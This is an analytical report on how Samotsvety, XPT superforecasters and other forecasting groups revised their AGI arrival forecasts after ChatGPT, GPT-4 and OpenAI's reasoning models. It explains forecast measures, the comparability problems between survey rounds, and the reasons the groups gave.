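# How elite forecasting teams revised their AGI dates after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and reasoning models

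## AGI forecasts, the groups that make them, and how a revision is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Since 2022, some forecasts of when AGI will arrive have come from groups whose members were selected for predicting other events accurately. Over the same period, OpenAI released ChatGPT, then GPT-4, then the first of its reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before answering. This report examines how the forecasters with the best records revised their AGI dates after those releases.

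Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that AGI forecasts had moved from mid-century towards the near term over about five years. Their review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models that project trends in computing power. It is harder to establish how far a particular group moved its forecast, when it did so, and whether it was still answering the same question.

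Forecasters define AGI differently. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The forecasting team Samotsvety asked its members about a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to identify the machine, against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The same person could reasonably give a different date for each definition without changing their view of AI.

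### Who the forecasters are

Superforecasters got their name in a tournament on world events run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project won it with thousands of online volunteers. Each year its organisers named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them on teams together, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. People can also earn the label through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public platform (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters' track records come mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within about a year, and nobody yet knows how well their accuracy carries over to longer horizons. Questions resolving in 2030 will help show how short-run accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years, according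 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Samotsvety, a private team, also has a scored track record. It won the CSET-Foretell forecasting competition (later INFER) in 2020 and 2021. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, its relative score in 2021 was −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the runner-up (lower is better). Some of its members have since become superforecasters. In this report, "elite forecasting group" means any team with a record like this, with or without the official "superforecaster" label.

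Metaculus is a website where members of the public post forecasts. Its Community Prediction combines the forecasts of everyone who answers a question, not those of a selected team. The site's Pro Forecasters are a separate group. In October 2022, the Community Prediction for the date of AGI combined forecasts from 314 people. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed AGI forecasts around that time, judged that Metaculus had a strong general record but that its accuracy on long-range AI questions was unclear.

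The comparison includes AI researchers because they know the technology, although they were not selected for forecasting skill. For its 2022 survey, the organisation AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Epoch AI pointed out that researchers who expect AGI soon may be more inclined to answer a survey about it.

### How to read an AGI forecast

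The basic unit of an AGI forecast is the probability that AGI arrives by a given year, such as a 20% chance by the end of 2035. Probabilities for several years together outline a distribution. The invented example below shows the forecast of someone in January 2023 who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

| By the end of | Chance of AGI | Chance of AGI, assuming it arrives by 2100 |
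|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 10% |
| 2035 | 20% | 25% |
| 2045 | 40% | 50% |
| 2055 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2065 | 60% | 75% |
| 2085 | 72% | 90% |
| 2100 | 80% | 100% |

The median date is the year at which the chance reaches 50%, which is 2055 in the middle column. This person thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before then as to arrive later or never, so the median is not a prediction that it will arrive in 2055. Forecasters often add a range, usually from the year at 10% to the year at 90%. Here the range starts soon after 2030 and has no upper end this century, because the chance never reaches 90%.

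The right-hand column shows the same forecast on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100. Each figure is the middle figure divided by 0.8, which puts the 50% mark in 2045. This conditional date is ten years earlier than the plain median, though the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed. A reader who compared a conditional date from one survey with a plain median from another would see a revision that nobody had made. The gap widens as the chance of no AGI by 2100 grows. If that chance were 50%, the plain median would be 2100, while the conditional date could still be 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked panelists first for the probability that AGI would come before 2100, then for the year they expected it if it did.

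### Three measures of a revision

The measure used in headlines is the number of years between the old median date and the new one. A less common measure is the percentage decrease in the remaining wait, which is the time from the day of the forecast to the median date. A revision can also be measured as the change in the probability of AGI by a fixed year, such as 2030.

A change in a probability can be measured in percentage points or in log-odds. If *p* is the probability, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are useful because of Bayes' rule, which says that new odds equal old odds multiplied by a factthat depends on how much better the evidence fits a world with AGI by 2030 than a world without it. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so two people who start from different probabilities but read the same evidence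 in the same way should move by the same amount in log-odds, even though their changes in percentage points can be quite different. For example, going from 1% to 2% and going from 50% to 67% both roughly double the odds, which adds about 0.7 to the log-odds.

Two invented forecasters, each asked in January 2023 and again in January 2025, show how far the measures can pull apart.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
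|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2060, then 2050 | 2033, then 2029 |
| Years moved | 10 earlier | 4 earlier |
| Remaining wait | 37 years, then 25 (down 32%) | 10 years, then 4 (down 60%) |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 5%, then 10% (up 5 points) | 40%, then 55% (up 15 points) |
| Change in log-odds for 2030 | +0.75 | +0.61 |

A revised its forecast more than B when measured by years moved or log-odds, but B revised more when measured by percentage points or the proportional cut in the remaining wait. The choice of measure matters whenever a group that began with late dates is compared to one that began with early dates, because the late group has more room to move its dates earlier. For example, a forecaster with a median of 2029 cannot move it ten years earlier.

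The passage of time also complicates measuring revisions. Someone who always answers "20 years away" means 2043 in January 2023 and 2045 in January 2025. The date moves a year later each year, which looks like growing doubt, but the remaining wait has not changed. This answer need not be careless, since anyone who gives AGI the same 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived will keep saying "20 years". For a forecaster who says 2043 both times, years moved is zero, but the wait has dropped from 20 years to 18 without any revision.

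A forecaster whose median date stays the same may still have revised their view. Suppose the forecaster in the first table had put 2 of those 8 points on AGI arriving before 2025. When 2025 begins without AGI, those 2 points drop out and the remaining probabilities scale up to total 100%. With no other news, the median moves from 2055 to about 2056, so a forecaster who still says 2055 must have seen evidence for earlier arrival. The shift is small for people with late medians and much larger for people who had put high odds on the next few years.

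Of the three measures, the probability for a fixed year is probably the best guide to how strong a forecaster judged the evidence to be. The claim that a rational forecaster's revisions should have no predictable direction is also about this probability. It can change even when the median doesn't, since a group could double its chance of AGI by 2030 from 8% to 16% without moving its median. But many groups publish only a median, so their revisions have to be compared by date, and it is then best to consider both the number of years the date moved and the remaining wait.

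### What makes a revision clean

A change in a published forecast shows that the forecasters changed their minds only if the question wording, the people and the method of combining their answers stayed the same. Measuring a revision after a particular event also requires one forecast from before the event and one from after it.

AGI forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a single definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, as much as forecaster A's whole revision. Differences between definitions can have a far larger effect. In one survey of AI researchers, the median dates for machines able to do every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

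A group's median forecast can change without any member revising their answer if different people respond in each round. Suppose five forecasters answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2080, for a median of 2040. If the two with the latest dates skip the second round and the others repeat their answers, the median becomes 2035. Drop-out on this scale is plausible. In the panel that Murphy and colleagues run, which puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and the public about once a month, the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second. Comparing only matched respondents, those who answered both times, avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2026 for the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered a question about AI's impact nine months earlier.

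The method used to combine individual forecasts affects the result. If three people put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 5%, 20% and 80%, the median is 20% and the plain average is 35%. The geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root, gives a probability of about 27%. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median does quite well across many settings. For measuring a revision, though, using the same method each time matters more than which method is used. When Epoch AI reworked Samotsvety's individual forecasts, fitting a curve to each and pooling them by the geometric mean of odds, its figures differed slightly from the team's own.

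The two forecasts need to date from shortly before and shortly after the event. Forecasts from 2020 and 2024 fall on either side of ChatGPT's release, but many other things also happened between them, so the change cannot be attributed to ChatGPT alone.

A revision that fails one of these conditions can still be informative if readers can see how the failure affected it. For example, if a group publishes each member's forecast under a name or number, a reader can exclude anyone who joined after the earlier forecast and recalculate the median.

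### The releases that serve as markers

Four dates recur in the record of revisions:

- 30 November 2022, ChatGPT: a free chatbot that could hold a conversation, take follow-up questions and admit mistakes, open to anyone.
- 14 March 2023, GPT-4: scores at human level on a range of professional and academic exams, from a model that also accepted images.
- 12 September 2024, o1-preview: an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, whose accuracy rose with the time it spent working on a problem.
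- 20 December 2024, o3 (announced, not yet released): a quarter of the problems solved on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics on which earlier models had managed no more than 2%.

How much a forecaster learned from each release depended on what they already knew. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, but OpenAI had fine-tuned it from a model that finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). For someone who followed language models closely, the launch was probably better evidence about public demand than about what AI could do.

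GPT-4 was a clearer step in ability. OpenAI's *GPT-4* reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* later found that the comparison group was skewed heavily towards people retaking the exam after failing it. Against first-time takers, it estimated that GPT-4 scored in the 62nd percentile and GPT-3.5 around the 2nd, which is still a large jump. But anyone who revised a forecast in the spring of 2023 was working from the top-10% figure.

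o1-preview was notable for its training method as well as its scores. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, taught it to break problems into steps, recognize its errors and try other approaches. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1-preview solved 45% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 9% for the earlier GPT-4o. Forecasters could now take into account a way of improving models that did not depend only on making them bigger.

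The o3 results arrived three months later. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), added a note after the report was written because o3 had broken through on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He also cautioned that there was no public information about how o3 performed on open-ended, real-world work. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the model's FrontierMath score as 25.2%, but Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that Epoch AI's own test the following April produced a lower score.

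ChatGPT and GPT-4 came 104 days apart, and o1-preview and o3 came 99 days apart, with eighteen months between the two pairs. A group that forecasts once or twice a year can therefore separate the effects of the 2022 and 2023 chatbots from those of the 2024 reasoning models, but it can rarely separate ChatGPT's effect from GPT-4's, or o1's from o3's.

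## Samotsvety's revision from September 2022 to January 2023

Samotsvety published one collective AGI forecast shortly before ChatGPT came out and another shortly after. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the group as a team on the Foretell platform. Over time they invited others with strong forecasting records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, with a few from INFER and Metaculus. Some strong forecasters also joined through social connections. Lifland (2022), in *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long taken AI risk seriously.

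Most Samotsvety members had read, or at least skimmed, Joseph Carlsmith's long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and the group went through it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five members had some expertise in AI.

### The forecast before ChatGPT

In September 2022 Lifland surveyed the group, partly because the FTX Foundation had asked for its views. The foundation was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and AI was one of its main funding priorities. Samotsvety reported that the eleven members who answered gave a combined forecast of a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Individual answers ranged from 10% to 70% for the 20-year forecast and from 45% to 80% for 2100.

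The foundation supplied the definition of AGI, which Beckstead and colleagues (2022) set out in full later that month in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. They asked readers to imagine a world in which, for any job a human can do, including running a company, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. AGI would count as developed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as the one such a world would go through. The systems didn't have to replace people in every job, and AI that caused human extinction would count automatically. Beckstead's own forecast was 20% by January 2043, well below Samotsvety's 32% for almost the same date. Some superforecasters also answered a question with this definition (see the section on definitions).

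Lifland combined the answers by dropping the highest and the lowest, then taking the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine. This trimming stops one extreme forecaster from moving the result much. He also calculated a separate result for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined. It was 26% for the next 20 years and 77% for 2100, slightly below the full group's figure for 20 years and slightly above it for 2100.

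Lifland published no reasons with these figures, because the forecasters were short of time. The group's later account is therefore the only source on what changed by January.

### The forecast after ChatGPT

Epoch AI then asked Samotsvety for new figures for its literature review. The group met on 21 January 2023, 52 days after ChatGPT's release and 52 days before GPT-4's. Three days later, Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published eight individual forecasts and their averages in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*.

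| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Year at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2041 |

The new question used the adversarial Turing test, which an AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants.

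The eight forecasters' dates for a 50% chance of AGI have a mean of 2041 and a median of 2038. The mean is slightly later than the typical forecaster's date because of F8 and F9. The other six reached 50% between 2034 and 2039. Epoch AI's pooled version of the same answers reaches 50% in 2043, and the mean, median and pooled date are each a correct summary of Samotsvety's forecast.

The forecasters differed in how they spread probability over time as well as in their 50% dates. F1 had the earliest 50% date but added only three points between 2050 and 2100, which suggests F1 thought AGI would come fairly soon or probably not at all. F4 gave AGI by 2050 a much lower probability than F1 did, but gave 93% for 2100, the highest in the group.

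Forecasters F1 and F6 gave no year for a 90% chance of AGI. Both thought a catastrophe might prevent it, and put the probability that it ever arrives at between 80% and 90%. The published mean for the 90% date, 2164, covers only the other six forecasters, so it excludes the two who thought AGI least likely ever to arrive. If their missing dates are counted as later than all the others, the median 90% date is 2225.

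The group's 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The forecasters thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict, though they called this highly uncertain.

### How large the revision was

The September question covered the next 20 years, or until late 2042. Nobody in January gave a probability for that year, but a straight line between the January averages for 2030 and 2050 gives an estimate of 50% by the end of 2042. Epoch AI's pooled median of 2043 implies nearly the same figure.

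| | September 2022 | January 2023 | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by late 2042 | 32% | about 50% | +18 | +0.75 |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 81% | +8 | +0.46 |

The odds of AGI by late 2042 slightly more than doubled in just over four months. If both questions had meant the same thing, this would imply evidence that favoured AGI by that date about two to one. Yagudin, Mann and Sempere described the September figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, which is fair for 2100 but understates the change for 2042.

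The forecasters mostly shifted probability to earlier years within the century. In September, they placed 44% of their total probability of AGI by 2100 in the years up to late 2042. By January, that share had risen to about 62%. They had become somewhat more confident that AGI would arrive this century, and considerably more confident that it would arrive in its first half.

It is harder to say how many years the median moved, because the group published no median date in September. A straight line between its two September figures reaches 50% in about 2068. The curve was probably steeper at the start, which would put the median earlier, perhaps around 2060. That would mean the median moved about 20 years earlier, but this estimate depends on a guess about the shape of the September curve.

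### What changed besides the forecasters' views

The September and January forecasts are not strictly comparable because the method of combining the answers changed, but the change made almost no difference. Applying Lifland's trimmed geometric mean of odds to the eight January forecasts gives 30% by 2030, 64% by 2050 and 82% by 2100, each within about one percentage point of the published averages.

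The number of forecasters fell from eleven to eight. Samotsvety described the two groups as very similar, and the lists of names mostly support this. Eight people appear on both lists. Juan Cambeiro, Molly Hickman and Alex Lyzhov are only on the September list, and Aaron Ho and Vidur Kapur are only on the January list. The January list has ten names for eight forecasts because it includes people who only joined the discussion, so at least six of the eight forecasts came from September forecasters.

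The departures alone are unlikely to explain the change, but they could account for a few of the 18 points if the people who left were somewhat more doubtful than those who stayed. Lifland did not publish individual answers for September, so matching respondents is impossible, but the published range limits how large the effect could be. If the eight people on both lists made the eight January forecasts, and the three who left had all given the lowest September answer, 10%, then the remaining eight would already have averaged about 45% in September, and hardly anyone would have needed to revise. This is unlikely because, as Lifland explained in the comments under his post, a few of the questions had one or two outliers at each end, with the other forecasts relatively close together.

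How the group collected answers may also have affected the forecasts. Lifland had sent out surveys, whereas in January the group met to discuss its predictions. Discussion spreads good arguments, but it can also lead people to move their numbers closer to each other's.

The change in definition is the most serious problem in comparing the two forecasts. The September forecast was about AI transforming the world, while the January forecast was only about somebody developing a system able to pass the Turing test. Such a system could easily come first, because a transformation takes time even after the technology exists, and the test sets no limit on what the system may cost to run.

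It could also come much later. Sempere (2023) argued in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, a blog post dated the day of the meeting, that there may still be ways to identify AI models as they grow more capable. Image models, for instance, might carry hidden watermarks or fail to draw hands and teeth properly. A judge trying to unmask an AI needs only one such sign, even if the AI could do most people's jobs.

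A commenter called aogara made this objection when the January forecast appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that edge cases in the definition strongly influenced the estimates and made them less informative. An AI might still fail the test long after becoming able to transform the economy or take over the world, or it might pass while regulation or high running costs kept its effects small. Aogara suggested forecasting economic impact, existential risk or the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of any earlier year's.

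Yagudin agreed that the definition was imperfect, but said the group had told its forecasters to read it "in spirit" to avoid such cases. A week later aogara accepted this but replied that the underlying concept "breaks down in important ways", because AI could gain different abilities, and become dangerous, at different times.

The instruction probably brought the January question closer to September's than the wording suggests. Forecasters who ignored watermarks and badly drawn hands were presumably thinking of AI that matches capable people at all kinds of tasks, and such AI would bring about much of the transformation in the FTX definition. But each forecaster had to decide privately what the spirit of the definition was, which would also make the forecast difficult to score. The two forecasts alone cannot show how many of the 18 points came from the change of question, or even whether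 the change made the revision look larger or smaller than it was.

### The reasons the group gave

Yagudin, Mann and Sempere gave several reasons for the change, including that the forecasters had spent more time thinking about the topic. Part of that thinking was about how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments they heard. People who find the case for AGI convincing tend to spend years improving it, while doubters move on to other work, so the case may look stronger than it is. This worry favors later dates, but the group still moved to earlier ones.

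The forecasters were also relying less on base rates, which estimate the chance of an event from how often similar events have happened. Some of them still used Laplace's rule of succession, among other models. After *n* failed attempts, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(*n* + 2). Counting each year from 1956, when AI became a recognised field, to 2022 as a failed attempt at AGI gives 67 failures, and so a chance of about 1.4% for 2023 and about 23% for the next 20 years. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" refine the rule, partly by dropping its assumption that the first attempt had an even chance of success, and give only an 11% chance of AGI by 2050.

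By January the group relied more on direct questions, such as what AI progress would look like year by year, how likely a slowdown was and whether there would be a war over Taiwan. Epoch AI considered this shift a large factor in the revision. Switching between published models cannot explain the January figures. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates when developers could afford the computing power to train a system comparable to a brain, gives 47% by 2050. No mixture of Cotra's model and Davidson's can exceed 47%, and Samotsvety's average was 63%, so the forecasters must have had their own view that progress would be faster.

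Their remaining reasons were that they had spent significant time using state-of-the-art systems, that they had seen other people build new and exciting applications on top of them, and that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

They did not mention ChatGPT by name, but it was probably part of what they had in mind, since they were trying out the latest systems in January 2023. They didn't say how much each reason counted, though, and thinking longer or trusting a different kind of model can change a forecast without any new release. Lifland had written in September that his 80% for transformative AI by 2100 could end up between 60% and 90% after more reflection and discussion. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the whole revision to ChatGPT, or even to the recent progress of language models in general.

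### No later collective date

Samotsvety has not published a collective AGI date since January 2023, and its own list of posts contained no later one as of May 2026. The group's record therefore includes only one revision and ends before GPT-4's release.

The closest follow-up came in October 2024, when Samotsvety (2024) asked seven members how likely catastrophes were to kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. Their combined estimate for AI was 10%, with individual estimates from 1% to 40%. One forecaster commented that superintelligence had about a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. This estimate can't extend the group's series of AGI forecasts because it comes from one person and concerns a more demanding milestone.

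Outsiders also can't check how well the group predicted AI in the short run. In January 2023, a forum reader asked whether its members were forecasting AI developments for the coming year, which would help people decide how much weight to give the long-range forecasts. Yagudin replied that he had written down some loose expectations for the next generation of language models and had encouraged others to do the same, but didn't intend to share his on the forum.

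80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review that includes Metaculus figures from February 2026, still uses the January 2023 figures for Samotsvety. It also lists the group under Metaculus's four-part definition of AGI, which includes robotic abilities that the adversarial Turing test doesn't require. Some newer forecasts come from people connected with the group. Lifland now publishes with the AI Futures Project, most recently in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A later section covers that series and the one from the forecasting team Sentinel.

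## Superforecasters in the 2022 risk tournament and after ChatGPT and GPT-4

In the autumn of 2022, superforecasters expected AGI much later than Samotsvety did. The fullest record of their views comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, 30 days before ChatGPT's release, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

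### How the tournament worked

The participants forecast in four stages. They first worked alone, then debated and forecast in online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second debate and a new set of forecasts (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). In the last stage, participants saw another team's reasoning before settling their final numbers.

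Accuracy is hard to reward when a question won't resolve until 2060 or 2100, so for these questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In a test by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), forecasters randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group that had neither incentive. But a test of accuracy needs questions with known answers, so it can't show how well the method works over several decades. Forecasters who all share the same mistake can still predict each other perfectly.

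### The dates given before ChatGPT

In one question, participants gave the year in which a single, publicly known AI system would first meet four criteria:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test reliably;
- answer questions very well across many fields of expertise;
- do very well on interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS;
- learn to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours or less.

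The organisers called this "advanced AI". Another question asked participants for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would say by a given year that AGI exists. The table gives the median answers.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
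| *People answering* | *32–34* | *23–24* | *9* |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| *People answering* | *27–32* | *12–15* | *5* |

Fewer than half of the 80 superforecasters answered either question. There were so few AI experts that replacing one or two of them could have noticeably changed the group's medians.

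The superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 about a 1% chance. Less than three months later, Samotsvety's average for 2030 was 31%, on a question that also used an adversarial Turing test. On the day the XPT closed, the Metaculus community's median dates for two related questions were 2028 and 2040. Differences in wording explain some of these gaps, but probably not all of the gap between 1% and 31%.

A straight line between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2077, so they seem to have expected a system to meet the four criteria well before Bostrom would call anything AGI. Hadshar also estimated their view by putting some of their other XPT forecasts into Cotra's biological anchors model. This gave about a 20% chance that developers could afford the computing power for transformative AI by 2050, and a median date of about 2080. The close match with the answers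 to the Bostrom question suggests that the late dates weren't specific to one question, although the model still used Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power such a system needs.

Between the start and end of the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts widened by 35%.

### What the teams argued

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. One team thought its main disagreement was between people who projected from very recent trends and people who took the long view. A few members had median dates within a decade because of the models released in the previous year or two. Others pointed out that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions had failed.

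The case for earlier dates rested mostly on recent progress:

- Text and image models were producing better results than most people had imagined at that stage.
- DeepMind's Gato had shown that one system could handle many different kinds of task.
- According to the scaling hypothesis, developers could reach AGI with larger models and more computing power, without new theoretical breakthroughs.
- Other forecasters had moved. One team noted that the Metaculus median for a weaker form of AGI had come six years closer that year, and that Cotra had also brought her dates forward.

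One team reasoned that if language models kept improving as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and as rumours about GPT-4 suggested they would, one might pass the Turing test within a decade. Anyone who already expected GPT-4 to be much stronger had less reason to revise their forecasts when it came out.

Several teams, however, doubted that larger models would be enough. Earlier approaches to AI had also made dramatic gains before reaching their limits, and growth can look exponential until it levels off. One team observed that most human behaviour had not been digitised, so there was no data on it to train on. Another argument was that if spending on the largest training runs had kept to its trend, it would have reached about $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies could pay. Teams also cited wars, regulation and AI experts' long record of overoptimism.

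Some reasons for giving late dates had little to do with AI's abilities. A participant might think that AGI was close and still doubt that anyone would build a single system with exactly these four skills, or bother to test it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Someone who gave a late date for this reason had no need to change it when ChatGPT came out.

### The follow-up survey

From November 2022 to February 2023, the institute surveyed the participants again, and 78 superforecasters responded. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, while the experts gave 25%. The survey defined AGI much as the FTX Foundation had, as cheap AI that could replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. For transformative AI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was 3.8%, while the experts gave 16%. Transformative AI meant a year in which inflation-adjusted world output was more than 15% above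 its highest level in any earlier year.

Nothing known from the months when ChatGPT came out explains the apparent large move towards later dates, from a median of 2060 for advanced AI to 13% by 2070. The Bostrom question suggests a similar move, since a straight line between its figures for 2050 and 2100 implies about 42% by 2070. Going from 42% to 13% in those months would require evidence nearly five times as likely in a world without AGI by 2070 as in a world with it.

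The difference in wording is a far better explanation. A system could meet all four criteria for advanced AI, or convince Bostrom, without being able to replace human workers cheaply. The respondents also differed, since most of the 78 superforecasters in the survey had not answered the Bostrom question in the tournament. Those in the survey worked alone, with no reward for accuracy.

They may have answered less carefully as a result. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years (by the end of 2072). Two extra years can hardly explain that difference. The gap was wider among the experts, at 36% and 61%.

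### The question asked in both rounds

One question had the same wording in the tournament and the survey: whether world output in any year up to 2100 will exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. The first column below covers only tournament participants who also answered the survey.

| Median probability (people answering) | Tournament | Follow-up survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
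| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The superforecasters barely moved. Their change is worth about +0.09 in log-odds, roughly an eighth of Samotsvety's revision for AGI by late 2042.

But this is a poor test of ChatGPT's effect. The survey opened in November, so some of the answers may be from before the release. The second round also had more than twice as many superforecasters as the first. Among AI experts, the median fell from 25% to 5%, but only five of them had answered in the tournament, so the drop probably came from the change in respondents rather than from ChatGPT.

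The superforecasters' survey answers are also inconsistent with each other, by more than their median changed. Transformative AI by 2070 is defined as the same growth event with an earlier deadline, so its probability can't be higher than the probability by 2100. Yet the median was 3.75% for 2070 (the 3.8% above, before rounding) and 3% for 2100, with the same number of superforecasters answering each question. That 0.75-point gap is three times the 0.25-point change from 2.75% to 3%.

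Finally, the question is about economic growth, and a forecaster can expect AGI without expecting growth of 15%. McCluskey (2023), an XPT participant, gave two reasons in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* why the question is an imperfect stand-in for AGI. Systems somewhat short of AGI might be enough to produce such growth. The question also covers only the human part of the economy, so it would not count the growth if an economy of digital minds doubled every month while output for biological humans stagnated, though McCluskey considered this scenario far-fetched.

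Judging by their answers to the repeated question, ChatGPT probably did not persuade many superforecasters to expect explosive growth. They could still have moved their AGI dates several years earlier without changing those answers.

### Sceptics and concerned experts after GPT-4

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the superforecasters and experts who debated AI risk in the XPT had not materially changed each other's views in four months. According to Morris, the institute had expected their views to converge and wanted to know why they hadn't. McCluskey considered the first round of persuasion moderately productive but complained that the persuasion stages dragged on for nearly three months.

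On 1 April 2023, 18 days after GPT-4's release, the institute began a smaller project with people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, because each side had to summarise the other's views and both sides searched together for evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the XPT, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant worked 31.

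The two groups largely agreed that very capable AI was likely to arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would then displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

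Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe damage, and that people would still be needed for a "long tail" of tasks. The displacement question was also hard to interpret. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), by Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, asked whether the question covered cases in which people choose to defer to AI advisers who represent their interests well. Rosenberg replied that it did, called the question "highly imperfect" and said the team wished they had asked about superintelligence. So the sceptics' answer of 2450 is not their date for AGI, or even for AI much more capable than people.

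The sceptics' 90% isn't evidence of a revision after GPT-4, even though it is higher than the superforecasters' 74.8% on the Bostrom question. The sceptics were a small group the institute had chosen for their low estimates of risk, and the definition covers only cognitive performance.

The institute did measure a change in their views on existential catastrophe, which it defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

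| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |

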